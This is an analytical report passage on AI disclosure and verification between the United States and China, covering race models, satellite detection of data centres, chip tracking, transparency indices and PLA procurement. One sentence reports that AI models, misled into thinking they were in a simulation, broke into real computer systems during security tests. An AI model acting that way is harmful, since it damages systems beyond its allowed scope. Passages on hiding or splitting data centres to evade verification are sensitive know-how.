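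In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced laboratories with evidence of danger issue a warning, compared with 28% of the others. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings, but the chance of an accident still falls by 0.024 percentage points. If a larger outside reward raises the return on reporting from 4 to 7, in the model's units, more laboratories issue warnings. The rival then speeds up after every warning, and the chance of an accident rises by 0.077 percentage points.

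A confidential channel works much better in the example, even though it reaches fewer defenders. When laboratories can warn either the public or only defenders, many advanced ones warn defenders privately. The rival then speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and accident risk falls by more than six times as much as before.

Without outside rewards, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk of an accident in this model. The laboratory would suffer from an accident too, so it issues a warning only if better defences outweigh the danger from a faster rival. Warnings would not always reduce the risk if the accident mainly threatened other people.

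The result would also change if the rival already knew from its own intelligence how advanced the laboratory was. A warning would then reveal only the danger, which is a reason to slow down.

### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

A technological leader can also trade disclosure for a rival's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models two rivals developing a technology whose benefits are mostly private but whose risks fall on everyone. The rival that is behind agrees not to pursue a particular kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries without nuclear weapons use civilian nuclear technology.

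The two rivals have no court to enforce their bargain, so they must be able to enforce it themselves. A cash payment may not work, because the leader could stop paying once it was too far ahead for the other side to threaten to catch up. Sharing knowledge keeps the other side close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks the bargain.

Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for winning are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. If it is too small, the one behind would rather try to win, and if it is too large, the leader has little to fear and no longer needs to share. The bargain does not require either side to monitor the other perfectly.

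In this kind of disclosure, the leader gives away know-how that makes its rival more capable, rather than declaring how many missiles it has. This is a loss under the simple count of facts, but in this model the leader accepts it to remove a competitor from the most dangerous part of the race.

### Rivals with unequal intelligence

The balances of −40 and +10 in the example with 100 facts assume zero-sum stakes, as does the treasure hunt. None of the models of agreements and races treats the whole conflict as zero-sum. Coe and Vaynman's states can make an agreement only because arming and fighting waste resources that they could otherwise divide. In the race models, a disaster harms both sides, even when each considers its rival's victory just as bad. Paarporn and Brown's players compete for a fixed prize, but the rival saves money by staying out.

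A shared danger gives rivals a reason to restrain themselves if disclosure shows that they are far apart. But when they are close in a decisive race, high enmity can outweigh the danger, so a shared danger does not always make openness safe. These results apply less the more a state expects a disaster to hit only its rival.

The race models of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues also fit badly because they assume that either all sides know each other's capabilities or none does. Suppose A's intelligence already shows it what B can do, while B knows only its own capability. Mutual disclosure would then mainly change B's behaviour. By the reasoning of Emery-Xu and colleagues, A should want B to know the truth if A is far ahead, because B would have less reason to gamble. If A's lead is small and the race is decisive, A should fear that B will cut corners once it realises how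 close it is. How much B learns would matter less than whether it discovers that it is far behind or close.

Coe and Vaynman's model is easier to adapt, because it includes how much a state can detect without the other's help. According to their online appendix, the main results still hold when both sides can arm. Suppose each side needs a 70% chance of detecting cheating, and A's satellites provide 75% while B's provide 30%. A could rely on its satellites, but B would need A to disclose information. A would then have to disclose more than it received. Letting B gain more information would be one of A's concessions for an agreement that saved both sides an arms race.

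Whether A could safely disclose the information depends on what B could do with it. If B's forces are too weak to exploit it, A can disclose it at little risk, in line with the Chinese argument about strong states. If B is strong enough to exploit it, the security requirement may rule out an agreement even though both sides would benefit from one.

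## What satellites and intercepts can show about a rival's AI

The argument that disclosure mainly helps the weaker side assumes that the stronger power already sees much of what its rival has. That was often true of Soviet missile silos, but only part of an AI programme is as visible. The programme needs buildings with a heavy power supply, where staff use specialised chips for training runs, the long computations that produce a model. Armed forces may then use the model's abilities. A government could know a rival's buildings well but almost nothing about its models.

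### Buildings and power supply

Large AI data centres are about as hard to hide from a camera as missile silos. For the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a trained imagery analyst examined commercial satellite pictures of two of them, looking for features that such sites tend to share. The main hall is usually the largest building in the area and has a flat, pale roof. Backup generators form rows of thin rectangles beside it, and cooling towers have big round fans. A warehouse can have the same outline as a data hall, but it has loading areas and no cooling plant. Most of these features are visible at a resolution of 50 centimetres, but the smaller fans on air-cooled chillers generally require pictures sharper than the Open Skies treaty's 30-centimetre limit.

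One of the two sites was in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the company Khazna announced a 100-megawatt data centre in October 2024. A free satellite picture with a resolution of only ten metres confirmed that work had begun by then. On April 21, 2025, Khazna said that the "steel structures" were complete. But a picture from April 3 showed that builders had not finished the foundations, and the visible steel was only nearing completion in August. The analyst acknowledged that Khazna might have meant something else by "steel structures". The company's schedule was also too optimistic. Khazna first promised a working site by the third quarter of 2025, then moved the end of the "initial project phase" to December 2026, which fitted the pictures better.

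The other site, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, was already running. The analyst identified three substations there. The local utility had given the capacities of two as 8 and 150 MW, and the third was about the size of the larger one, so it probably supplied another 150 MW, an estimate that matched the utility's plans. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, counted the cooling machines instead and estimated that the whole site used between 200 and 500 MW. The published figure was 300 MW. Photographs from a hired aircraft also showed that by April 2025 xAI had 35 temporary gas turbines on site, in breach of its permits, which covered 15. After public complaints xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite picture from October showed 12.

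In both cases the analyst knew where to look and had a press release, a permit or a utility's map to compare with the images. According to the study, satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. Its successes were therefore mostly in verifying what somebody had already disclosed, and they are weaker evidence that satellites can replace disclosure.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) roughly rated visual and infrared satellites as highly feasible ways of monitoring AI that could be ready in less than a year. Infrared sensors can help to show whether a data centre is in use, because constantly running and cooled chips may keep the building in a narrow temperature range all day. But they cautioned that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds, and may struggle to tell data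 centres from other industrial buildings. At the time, more than 80% of the electricity that data centres used went to work other than AI. A government could therefore start using a highly rated method soon and still learn little from it.

Cooling equipment can sometimes show whether a data center is suited to AI work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a three-zone Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia where only the western and southern zones have the cooling capacity that AI work needs. Epoch AI estimates that the computers on the campus draw 170 MW and are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers another site in Inner Mongolia, with 221 MW and the equivalent of 123,000 H100s. Epoch AI inferred that one building there would be running by the end of 2026 because it had all its chillers and lacked only a roof.

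Outsiders with commercial satellite images can measure a Chinese AI site in some detail once they know about it, but they know about few. Globaia's *The Build-out* reports that only three of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's data are Chinese, and attributes the small number to the limits of open sources. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group finds sites through company announcements, news, databases, social media and its own earlier research. An intelligence agency could search all of China systematically with its own satellites, so it has probably found more.

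### How small a site can be before it disappears

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight sets of proposals for controlling AI through its hardware. Six of the eight include satellite surveillance, but only two include cyber or signals intelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten then asked at what size each method of finding an undeclared site stops working. For satellites and power records, the answer depends mainly on whether ordinary buildings look the same:

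| Capacity in H100s | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units | Commercial buildings of all kinds |

A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. Just 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them stands out. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre shipping container. The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite pictures, and it detected every one above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten use this one analysis to put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW, and they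 acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

Power records are of limited use in identifying a rival's data centres. A data centre draws a high, steady load day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Obtaining the records normally requires the utility's cooperation, which a rival government won't provide, so foreign analysts would have to steal the data or estimate the load from pictures of substations. A state could also generate its own electricity off the grid, which would keep the load out of the utility's records.

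The 10 MW limit matters more as AI methods improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 H100s to train today would take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. A site with 1,200 H100s is well below the size that satellites reliably find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detecting hidden sites would be the first part of an AI agreement to fail, before tracking new chips or monitoring declared ones.

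This is a bigger problem for a treaty that bans some fixed, dangerous ability than for a government that wants to know whether its rival is ahead. More computing still tends to produce more capable models, so the leading projects will probably continue to need the largest sites, which will remain visible. The exception would be a leading project that divided its work among smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart consider a training run split across 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. They expect such runs to become practical, and think even a 30% increase in cost would not deter a state determined to cheat.

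A state can also hide a large site. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat hidden data centres as a separate problem from misuse of known ones, and consider satellite images only a supplement for solving it. They note that a data centre could be underwater, underground or disguised as another kind of facility. Vibration sensors can help with underground sites, but someone has to place them nearby, so they can confirm a suspicion but not search a country. Concealment carries its own risk of exposure, though. Few companies have built data centres underwater, and a government that hired one would increase the number of people who could reveal the site.

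### Chips

Satellites can't see through a roof to count chips. Analysts can estimate the number from the power supply if they know the type of chip, but the type is often a guess. Epoch AI's figure for the VNET site assumes Huawei's Ascend 910C. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, so the site's 221 MW could instead run about 170,000 H100s. That would provide nearly 40% more computing power than the Ascend chips, and the satellite images would look the same. Epoch AI is even less sure who uses the chips, saying only that it is "possibly" ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

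For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for buildings. Fewer than 20 plants make advanced AI chips, and the purchases leave a financial trail. They rate both financial intelligence and human sources as highly feasible. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has already used public data to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracing could eventually account for all but about a million chips worldwide, which would set a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

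Sales records are less useful for tracking smuggled chips than chips sold openly, and American officials' knowledge of smuggled chips seems to have been patchy. In 2025 Bloomberg found tenders and other documents in which Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 banned Nvidia chips, mostly in Xinjiang, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. Bloomberg then interviewed more than ten people, including American government investigators, who did not know about the construction in Xinjiang, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. Two former senior Biden administration officials estimated that China had only about 25,000 banned Nvidia chips in all.

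The two numbers don't necessarily conflict, because the companies may never have obtained the chips they planned to install. The investigators also probably didn't know everything the intelligence agencies knew. Still, the people responsible for tracing these chips had missed a large building project that appeared in public documents.

A later case suggests that American officials had better information. The Trump administration has alleged that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek obtained banned Nvidia Blackwell chips for operations in Inner Mongolia, according to Forkast. gentic.news' *DeepSeek's Blackwell Gambit* reports that a senior American official, speaking anonymously, said the chips were likely clustered in a data centre there. If that is right, someone in Washington had linked a particular company to a type of chip and a region, a link that satellite images alone could not have shown.

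### Training runs

A training run sends out no signal like the telemetry that American antennas could pick up from Soviet missile tests. The chips exchange enormous amounts of data while they train a model, but they do so over cables inside the data centre. Traffic on the outside connection is modest and irregular (a dataset coming in, a saved copy of the model going out), and Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator can disconnect the training network altogether.

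From outside, an analyst can mainly calculate an upper limit. Epoch AI puts the capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus at 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second, counting simple 8-bit operations. In 90 days at full speed it could therefore carry out

1.6 × 10²⁰ × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations

In practice the campus would manage much less, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Huawei could use the capacity to train one very large model or many small ones, or to answer customers' questions with existing models. Infrared pictures might show the campus running hot in every case.

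Such a limit is far too loose to check compliance with a treaty. The agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. By the same arithmetic, Horinger could exceed that in under two hours. Satellites provide much less information than physical access to the machines, and Scher and Thiergart think that even with such access, it would be hard to tell training from other work by power use alone if the operator was trying to disguise it.

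People are a better source. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in the technical paper on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 in the one on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 in the one on Google's Gemini. Any of them might have told an outsider what the company was training, or written about it in a message that someone could intercept. Baker and colleagues list national intelligence work as one of six methods that could eventually verify an AI agreement, and a state may be able to use it without the other side's consent. But they say its effectiveness is unclear. A government could restrict a secret project to a small, closely watched group, and the group could shrink further as AI takes over more of the research.

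### What a model can do, and for whom

Two models trained with equal amounts of computing can differ greatly in ability because one developer had better methods or data. Observing buildings and chips therefore reveals less about a rival's models than counting silos revealed about its missiles. Estimates based on buildings and chips also become less reliable as methods improve, because a government that used last year's relation between computing and ability would underestimate a rival that had since become more efficient.

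Anyone can test a released model, but for an unreleased one the most revealing source would be a stolen copy. Scher and Thiergart expect that it could take developers many years to secure model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, against the most capable states. Until then, a successful intrusion could give a rival the model itself, to run and examine as often as it liked. No Cold War satellite offered comparable access. An American agency that had stolen a Chinese laboratory's model would have little to learn from a Chinese briefing on it, and the same is true of a Chinese agency that had stolen an American model.

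Theft on this scale goes beyond what most people mean by NTM. The test-ban negotiators ruled out evidence from espionage, and a hacked copy of a model would be hard to present in public. The state that stole it would still learn less from any later disclosure.

Cooperative testing is also difficult, because the country being tested has to prove that it has supplied the real model, and the tester has to examine it without being able to steal it. Scher and Thiergart describe secure hardware that might allow this, but they doubt that existing chips would withstand a determined state. They also warn that the science of testing models is at an early stage, so even full access might not reveal everything a model can do.

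Military use is harder still to observe because the same data centre can serve both a bank and an air force. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the commercial intelligence company Strider and the American think tank SCSP, identified 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres. At least 88 of them, about a tenth, had documented ties to the PLA, the defence industry or organisations under American sanctions. Such ties are a clue to military use, but a company's tie to the PLA doesn't prove that the PLA uses its data centre.

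Satellites and antennas become more useful when armed forces use AI in the field. If a group of drones flew in a new formation, or a radar began to change frequency in unfamiliar ways, signals satellites might record it. Analysts would then have to work out whether a learned model, ordinary software or a skilled crew was responsible.

### Whether the surveillance gap persists

The first argument also depends on the weaker power seeing much less than the stronger one. China's satellites make that doubtful for anything as large as a building. In July 2026 the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* reported that the PLA had the use of more than 510 reconnaissance-capable satellites, with optical, radar and other sensors, out of 1,506 Chinese payloads in orbit. The real number is probably higher, because the Pentagon had already given the figure of 510 in December 2025, when it put the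 whole Chinese fleet at more than 1,189, according to SatNews' *DoD Report* (2025). The two totals may not count quite the same things, but so many launches probably added some reconnaissance satellites.

The United States is expanding its fleet too. In April the NRO (2026) said it had launched more than 200 satellites over the past few years, many of them for a new network of small spacecraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NRO's Proliferated Satellite Constellation Outperforming Expectations* dates the network's first launch to 2024 and calls it the largest government-operated satellite fleet. *SpaceX Launches US Spy Satellites Amid Growing China Space Threat* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the network's 16th launch took place on December 5, 2026.

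These figures do not show which country's satellites see more. The American count of Chinese satellites covers everything the PLA could draw on, while the NRO's figure leaves out commercial American satellites, which the government can also use. Neither figure measures how sharp the images are. Any difference between the two countries may not matter much for watching data centres, because these stay in place for years and the images that revealed the cooling towers in Memphis were commercially available.

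During the 2026 war in Iran, MizarVision, a Chinese firm in Hangzhou, used AI to analyse satellite pictures and other data and published details of American forces in the Middle East, including the number and types of aircraft at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Before the war it had posted images of two American carrier groups on their way to the region. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence 'exposing' U.S. forces* reported that the pictures appeared to include some from American and European companies. One of these, Vantor, said it does not sell to Chinese customers, and another, Planet Labs, denied that the wartime images came from its satellites. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute believed that MizarVision bought many of its pictures from a Chinese commercial satellite constellation.

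Some of the firms' claims went further. Jing'an Technology, also in Hangzhou, posted what it said was a recording of two American B-2 stealth bombers talking to each other, then deleted it. American officials doubted that Chinese firms could intercept such communications. Other analysts pointed out that the American operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, had surprised Beijing. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suspected that the firms' boasts were partly meant to make up for such failures. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth played down the help that adversaries were giving Iran, saying that "ultimately we move things around", which the owner of a data centre can't do.

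China probably knows roughly as much about American data centres as the United States knows about Chinese ones, and it may know more, because American companies and utilities publish more about theirs. Any large American advantage would have to be in knowing what the chips are doing and what the models can do. Satellites reveal little about either, so that knowledge depends on hacking, interception and informants.

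### What outsiders cannot know

Governments keep secret the facts that would show how large that advantage is. No one working from public sources knows how sharp the pictures from the newest American or Chinese spy satellites are, or which laboratories either country has penetrated. Published research on AI verification has the same gap. Baker and colleagues list research problems for chips and sensors but none for intelligence work, partly because their study is unclassified. Koopmanschap and Barten say that the smallest site a state could find depends on how well its agencies combine their methods, which is hard to estimate from public information.

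Officials' public statements are a poor guide to what their intelligence shows. Officials may describe Chinese progress confidently because they want tighter export controls, or vaguely because they want to protect an informant. They may also overrate how much their intelligence can tell them, as the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) feared some were doing during the SALT talks. That mistake would be easier to make about AI, because a clear picture of a data centre may make officials think they know what is inside.

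## What published sources show about American and Chinese AI

The argument that disclosure mainly helps the more open country holds only if one rival publishes much more than the other. In AI, it is fairer to test this by comparing American companies with Chinese companies, and the Pentagon with the PLA, than by comparing American companies with Chinese military work, as people often do. American companies publish a lot and Chinese military work is hard to see, but American companies would also look open beside the American armed forces, so the contrast partly reflects the difference between a company and an army.

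### What American companies publish and withhold

The leading American laboratories usually release each major model with a system card, a long document on what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), for example, Anthropic treated the model as having reached its lower risk threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which covers known types of these weapons. The laboratories also report some of their failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave, and reorganised it in October 2026.

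A foreign analyst can learn from these documents which dangers the companies worry about and roughly what their released models can do, but much less about how to build such a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private. OpenAI left the model's size, hardware, training data and training method out of its 2023 paper on GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

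Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that the company wants to "be extremely transparent", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei writing that "the public deserves to know what is going on". She proposes that the companies start by publishing how much computing they used to train each model, which they already know. A rival government would value that figure too, because satellite pictures of a data centre can only put an upper limit on it.

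Some information has become harder to get. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun holding back generative AI papers for six months if it considered them strategic. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a review of 13 model providers, warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly provide for private disclosure. When a company reports to American officials instead of the public, the Chinese government has a harder time learning about it, but the American government does not.

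New models can also go unreleased for some time. In June 2026, the Trump administration was still debating how best to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of safety and national security concerns, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Outsiders knew the two models existed but could not yet test them.

### A transparency score for each company

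The most systematic comparison of AI companies is an annual index from researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each something a company might disclose about its main model. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. It fell partly, it seems probable, because the researchers made several indicators harder to meet, but some companies had also stopped disclosing things they used to publish. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, compared with 74% a year earlier, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Anthropic was among the companies that prepared a report in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers had to assemble its information themselves.

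The two Chinese companies did poorly, with DeepSeek scoring 32 and Alibaba 26. They were in a middle group of seven, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The group averaged 36, which implies an average of about 39 for the five American companies, ten points above the two Chinese ones. That gap is small compared with the differences among American companies, since IBM scored 95 while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers traced most of the difference between American and foreign companies to what they disclose about how people use their models and the effects of that use.

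An intelligence analyst would weight the index's indicators differently. A company gets one point for disclosing how long it keeps users' data and one for disclosing a fact about the computing used in training, but only the second would help a rival judge the company's progress. Training data and computing were among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and design. So the large American companies may be well ahead in what they tell customers and regulators, but the index gives little reason to think they reveal more to a foreign government about how they build their models.

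The scores are also a year old. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers models such as Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and newer models have since replaced all three.

### What Chinese companies publish and withhold

Many leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, but the strongest American companies do not. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights on November 4. A month later it led the open-weight models on one independent index, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). An American agency can download such a model, while a Chinese agency would have to steal a leading American one.

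Open-weight models are also close to the best ones available. In June 2026 the Chinese model GLM-5.2 won praise in Silicon Valley for matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, meaning tasks a model carries out by itself over many steps. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios. Studying open models therefore reveals a good deal about the most advanced Chinese work that companies have released, though it may show little of the most advanced American work for a few months at a time.

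Chinese companies publish technical papers too. DeepSeek's December 2024 paper on its V3 model reported that the full training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Ritchie wants this kind of figure from American companies, though it excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and trial runs. Published weights also don't include the training data or the failed experiments, which helps explain how DeepSeek and Alibaba could release their models and still score so low on transparency. Meta also released its weights and scored about as low.

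These releases made commercial sense even without an order from Beijing. *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper for Congress from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that open models make it cheap to use AI across China's factories, logistics networks and robots. Companies can also have business reasons to close their models, and they have moved in both directions. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how Baidu, which had kept its models closed, began to release the weights of some of its flagships. In November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it said rivalled the models of Anthropic and OpenAI, but did not release the weights, Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

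Chinese companies disclose much less about their safety tests. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It found published safety results for 31 models, only nine of which had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

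The count gives every release equal weight and goes back five years, so it may understate how much the companies say about their newest flagships. For instance, after the count ended, Moonshot said it had removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). There is probably still a gap, because the largest American companies routinely issue system cards with their major models.

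The missing test results matter less to a rival government than to an ordinary customer. An American agency that has the weights can run its own tests instead of trusting the company's. But it can't learn from those tests what the Chinese government and the companies know about the models' dangers. SemiAnalysis acknowledged that the companies could have tested their models privately. At least one official body, the state-linked China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), has tested some of them. In July 2025 it evaluated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated nine as medium risk. CAICT has found serious risks in Chinese models but has published most of its results without naming the models, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI.

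Nobody outside China can be sure that its companies will keep publishing their best work. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* outlines three possibilities for a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos. Its developer might release it with little government interference, as Chinese companies do now. The government might restrict it to ministries at first, then extend access to trusted companies and later, with limits, to consumers. Or it might stay inside laboratories and ministries, with outsiders hearing only rumours of it. The second possibility would leave China about as open as the United States. Under the third, foreign governments would lose their best source on Chinese AI just when they most needed it.

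### What the PLA asks companies to build

The PLA publishes far more about its AI plans than its reputation suggests. Two studies from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University use its procurement documents from January 2023 to December 2024. The more recent study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals, in which a buyer describes what it wants and invites companies to bid. The researchers found the documents with keyword searches and a language model, used the model to translate them, and read a large subset, checking the original Chinese.

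One PLA request described a system for controlling more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. In others, the PLA asked for ways to detect American ships and submarines, interfere with satellite signals, or create and recognise deepfakes. It also asked for software to help officers make decisions, from forecasting political events to choosing targets.

A request can reveal more than its writer intended. In one, the PLA asked for AI to test the strength of various encryption methods, apparently including MISTY1, a standard that the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013. Probasco and colleagues inferred from this detail, which a satellite could not have supplied, that the PLA may want to read old intercepted messages as well as new ones.

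The PLA probably publishes such details because it needs help. Its traditional suppliers have struggled with AI, and it can't attract bids from companies it has never worked with unless it tells them what it wants. Most of the requests had small budgets, and many set deadlines of only three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. The documents included no major weapons systems or classified projects.

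The requests are good evidence of the PLA's aims but poor evidence of results, because the researchers could not tell whether a given request produced a working system or whether any unit used it. They also chose not to count the requests by military task, because many were too vague or covered several tasks. Their statements about what the PLA emphasises therefore depend on their own reading of the documents. Other people can't easily check that reading, because the documents are no longer online and the researchers withheld references to individual ones because of their sensitivity, though they invited readers to contact them with questions.

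### Who wins the contracts

The earlier Georgetown study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), used 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA had awarded to 1,560 organisations to identify suppliers. It looked more closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts, after crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parents.

Nearly three quarters of the 338 contract winners were companies that did not describe themselves as state-owned, and two thirds of these companies had started after 2010. Together the companies won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned enterprises or the research institutions. But 11 of the top 15 winners were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with ties to the defence industry. Both facts are useful to American officials, particularly because the United States had not sanctioned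 the great majority of the newer companies and research institutions. The classification is not certain, because it relies on what companies say about their owners, and McFaul and colleagues think many of the private companies have indirect links to the state.

The publicly visible contracts are small. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totalled $535.5 million over two years, or about $256,000 each. Estimates of China's yearly defence spending run to several hundred billion dollars, and even at $300 billion a year, these contracts would be less than 0.1 percent of the budget. The PLA must spend much more on AI than this, with the expensive work hidden from public view. A company that does well on a public contract may also get access to contracts that the PLA awards by invitation or without competition. Foreign analysts may therefore follow a project at the start but lose track of it once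 it succeeds.

The increase in notices over time is also hard to interpret. The PLA published 1,039 from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20%. (McFaul and colleagues report 16%, which doesn't match their own counts.) They read the rise as a significant expansion of AI purchases. It could equally mean that the PLA began announcing a larger share of its purchases, and public documents alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

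### What Chinese specialists write for each other

Tenders describe what the PLA wants, while journal articles sometimes describe what it lacks. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 130 Chinese articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrates on the 59 that discussed obstacles. People at the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of these, defence industry engineers and researchers wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. The other 11 had other authors or gave no affiliation.

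Many of the authors thought the PLA was behind the American armed forces in developing and fielding AI. They worried about collecting and managing military data, building advanced sensors, protecting networks and keeping communications working in a major war. They also doubted the PLA's procedures for testing new systems. Some feared that unreliable AI would kill civilians, hit friendly forces or escalate a conflict.

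This material is surprising from a country whose strategists defend ambiguity as a protection for the weak. Bresnick thinks the authors were unlikely to be misleading foreigners on purpose, because they were writing for Chinese colleagues. But they may have been mistaken. Academics outside the PLA probably know little about its most sensitive technology, and even officers may not know about the latest work or be allowed to discuss it. Fear of punishment could also have kept the harshest criticism out of print.

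Because open criticism can damage an author's career, Bresnick treated recommendations as signs of weakness. If an author recommended better sensors, Bresnick counted that as evidence that Chinese sensors were inadequate. That is often a sensible reading, but specialists in any country also recommend more spending on their own field when it is doing well. The articles are also now at least four years old, and all of them predate the tenders in the Georgetown collections.

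### How Beijing has narrowed access

Bresnick took the articles from a March 30, 2023 snapshot of China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), China's main academic database. Two days later, CNKI suspended many foreign subscribers' access to several collections, including theses, conference papers and statistical yearbooks, citing Chinese rules on sending data abroad. Most journal articles remained available, and CNKI later restored access to the other material. The suspension still gave foreign researchers a reason to keep their own copies, since a source they depended on could become unavailable at a few weeks' notice.

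In February 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and other government bodies issued rules on military information online, which took effect on March 1. The rules forbid websites and account holders to spread military secrets or undisclosed information on subjects such as weapons and operations. Foreign analysts have long relied on Chinese enthusiasts who post photographs of new ships and aircraft, and these enthusiasts now have more to fear. The effect on AI is probably smaller, because bystanders can't photograph a model the way they can a ship in a dockyard.

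It is less clear why the PLA's tenders disappeared from the web. Officials may have removed them because foreigners were reading them, or a website may have taken them down once bidding closed. The PLA could limit future tenders to registered Chinese suppliers, but it would then get fewer bids from the unfamiliar companies it was trying to reach, which would slow the work it wanted to protect.

Another barrier is that few foreigners can read the material. Bresnick notes that English-speaking experts have neglected most of the thousands of Chinese military writings. Language models have greatly lowered this barrier. GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model by 2025 standards, sorted and translated the 9,000 tenders. Some of what people call Chinese opacity was therefore a shortage of readers, and it will shrink even if Beijing publishes nothing more.

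### What the Pentagon publishes and conceals

The Pentagon discloses more about its rules and its large contracts than the PLA does. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on choosing targets, which Probasco and colleagues cite, is in the Pentagon's Freedom of Information reading room. The Pentagon's public directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in January 2023, requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before use. The PLA has no public equivalent for AI. Bresnick wrote in 2024 that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for what it calls "intelligentized warfare" (war with AI and other advanced technologies) and deliberately kept the definition vague.

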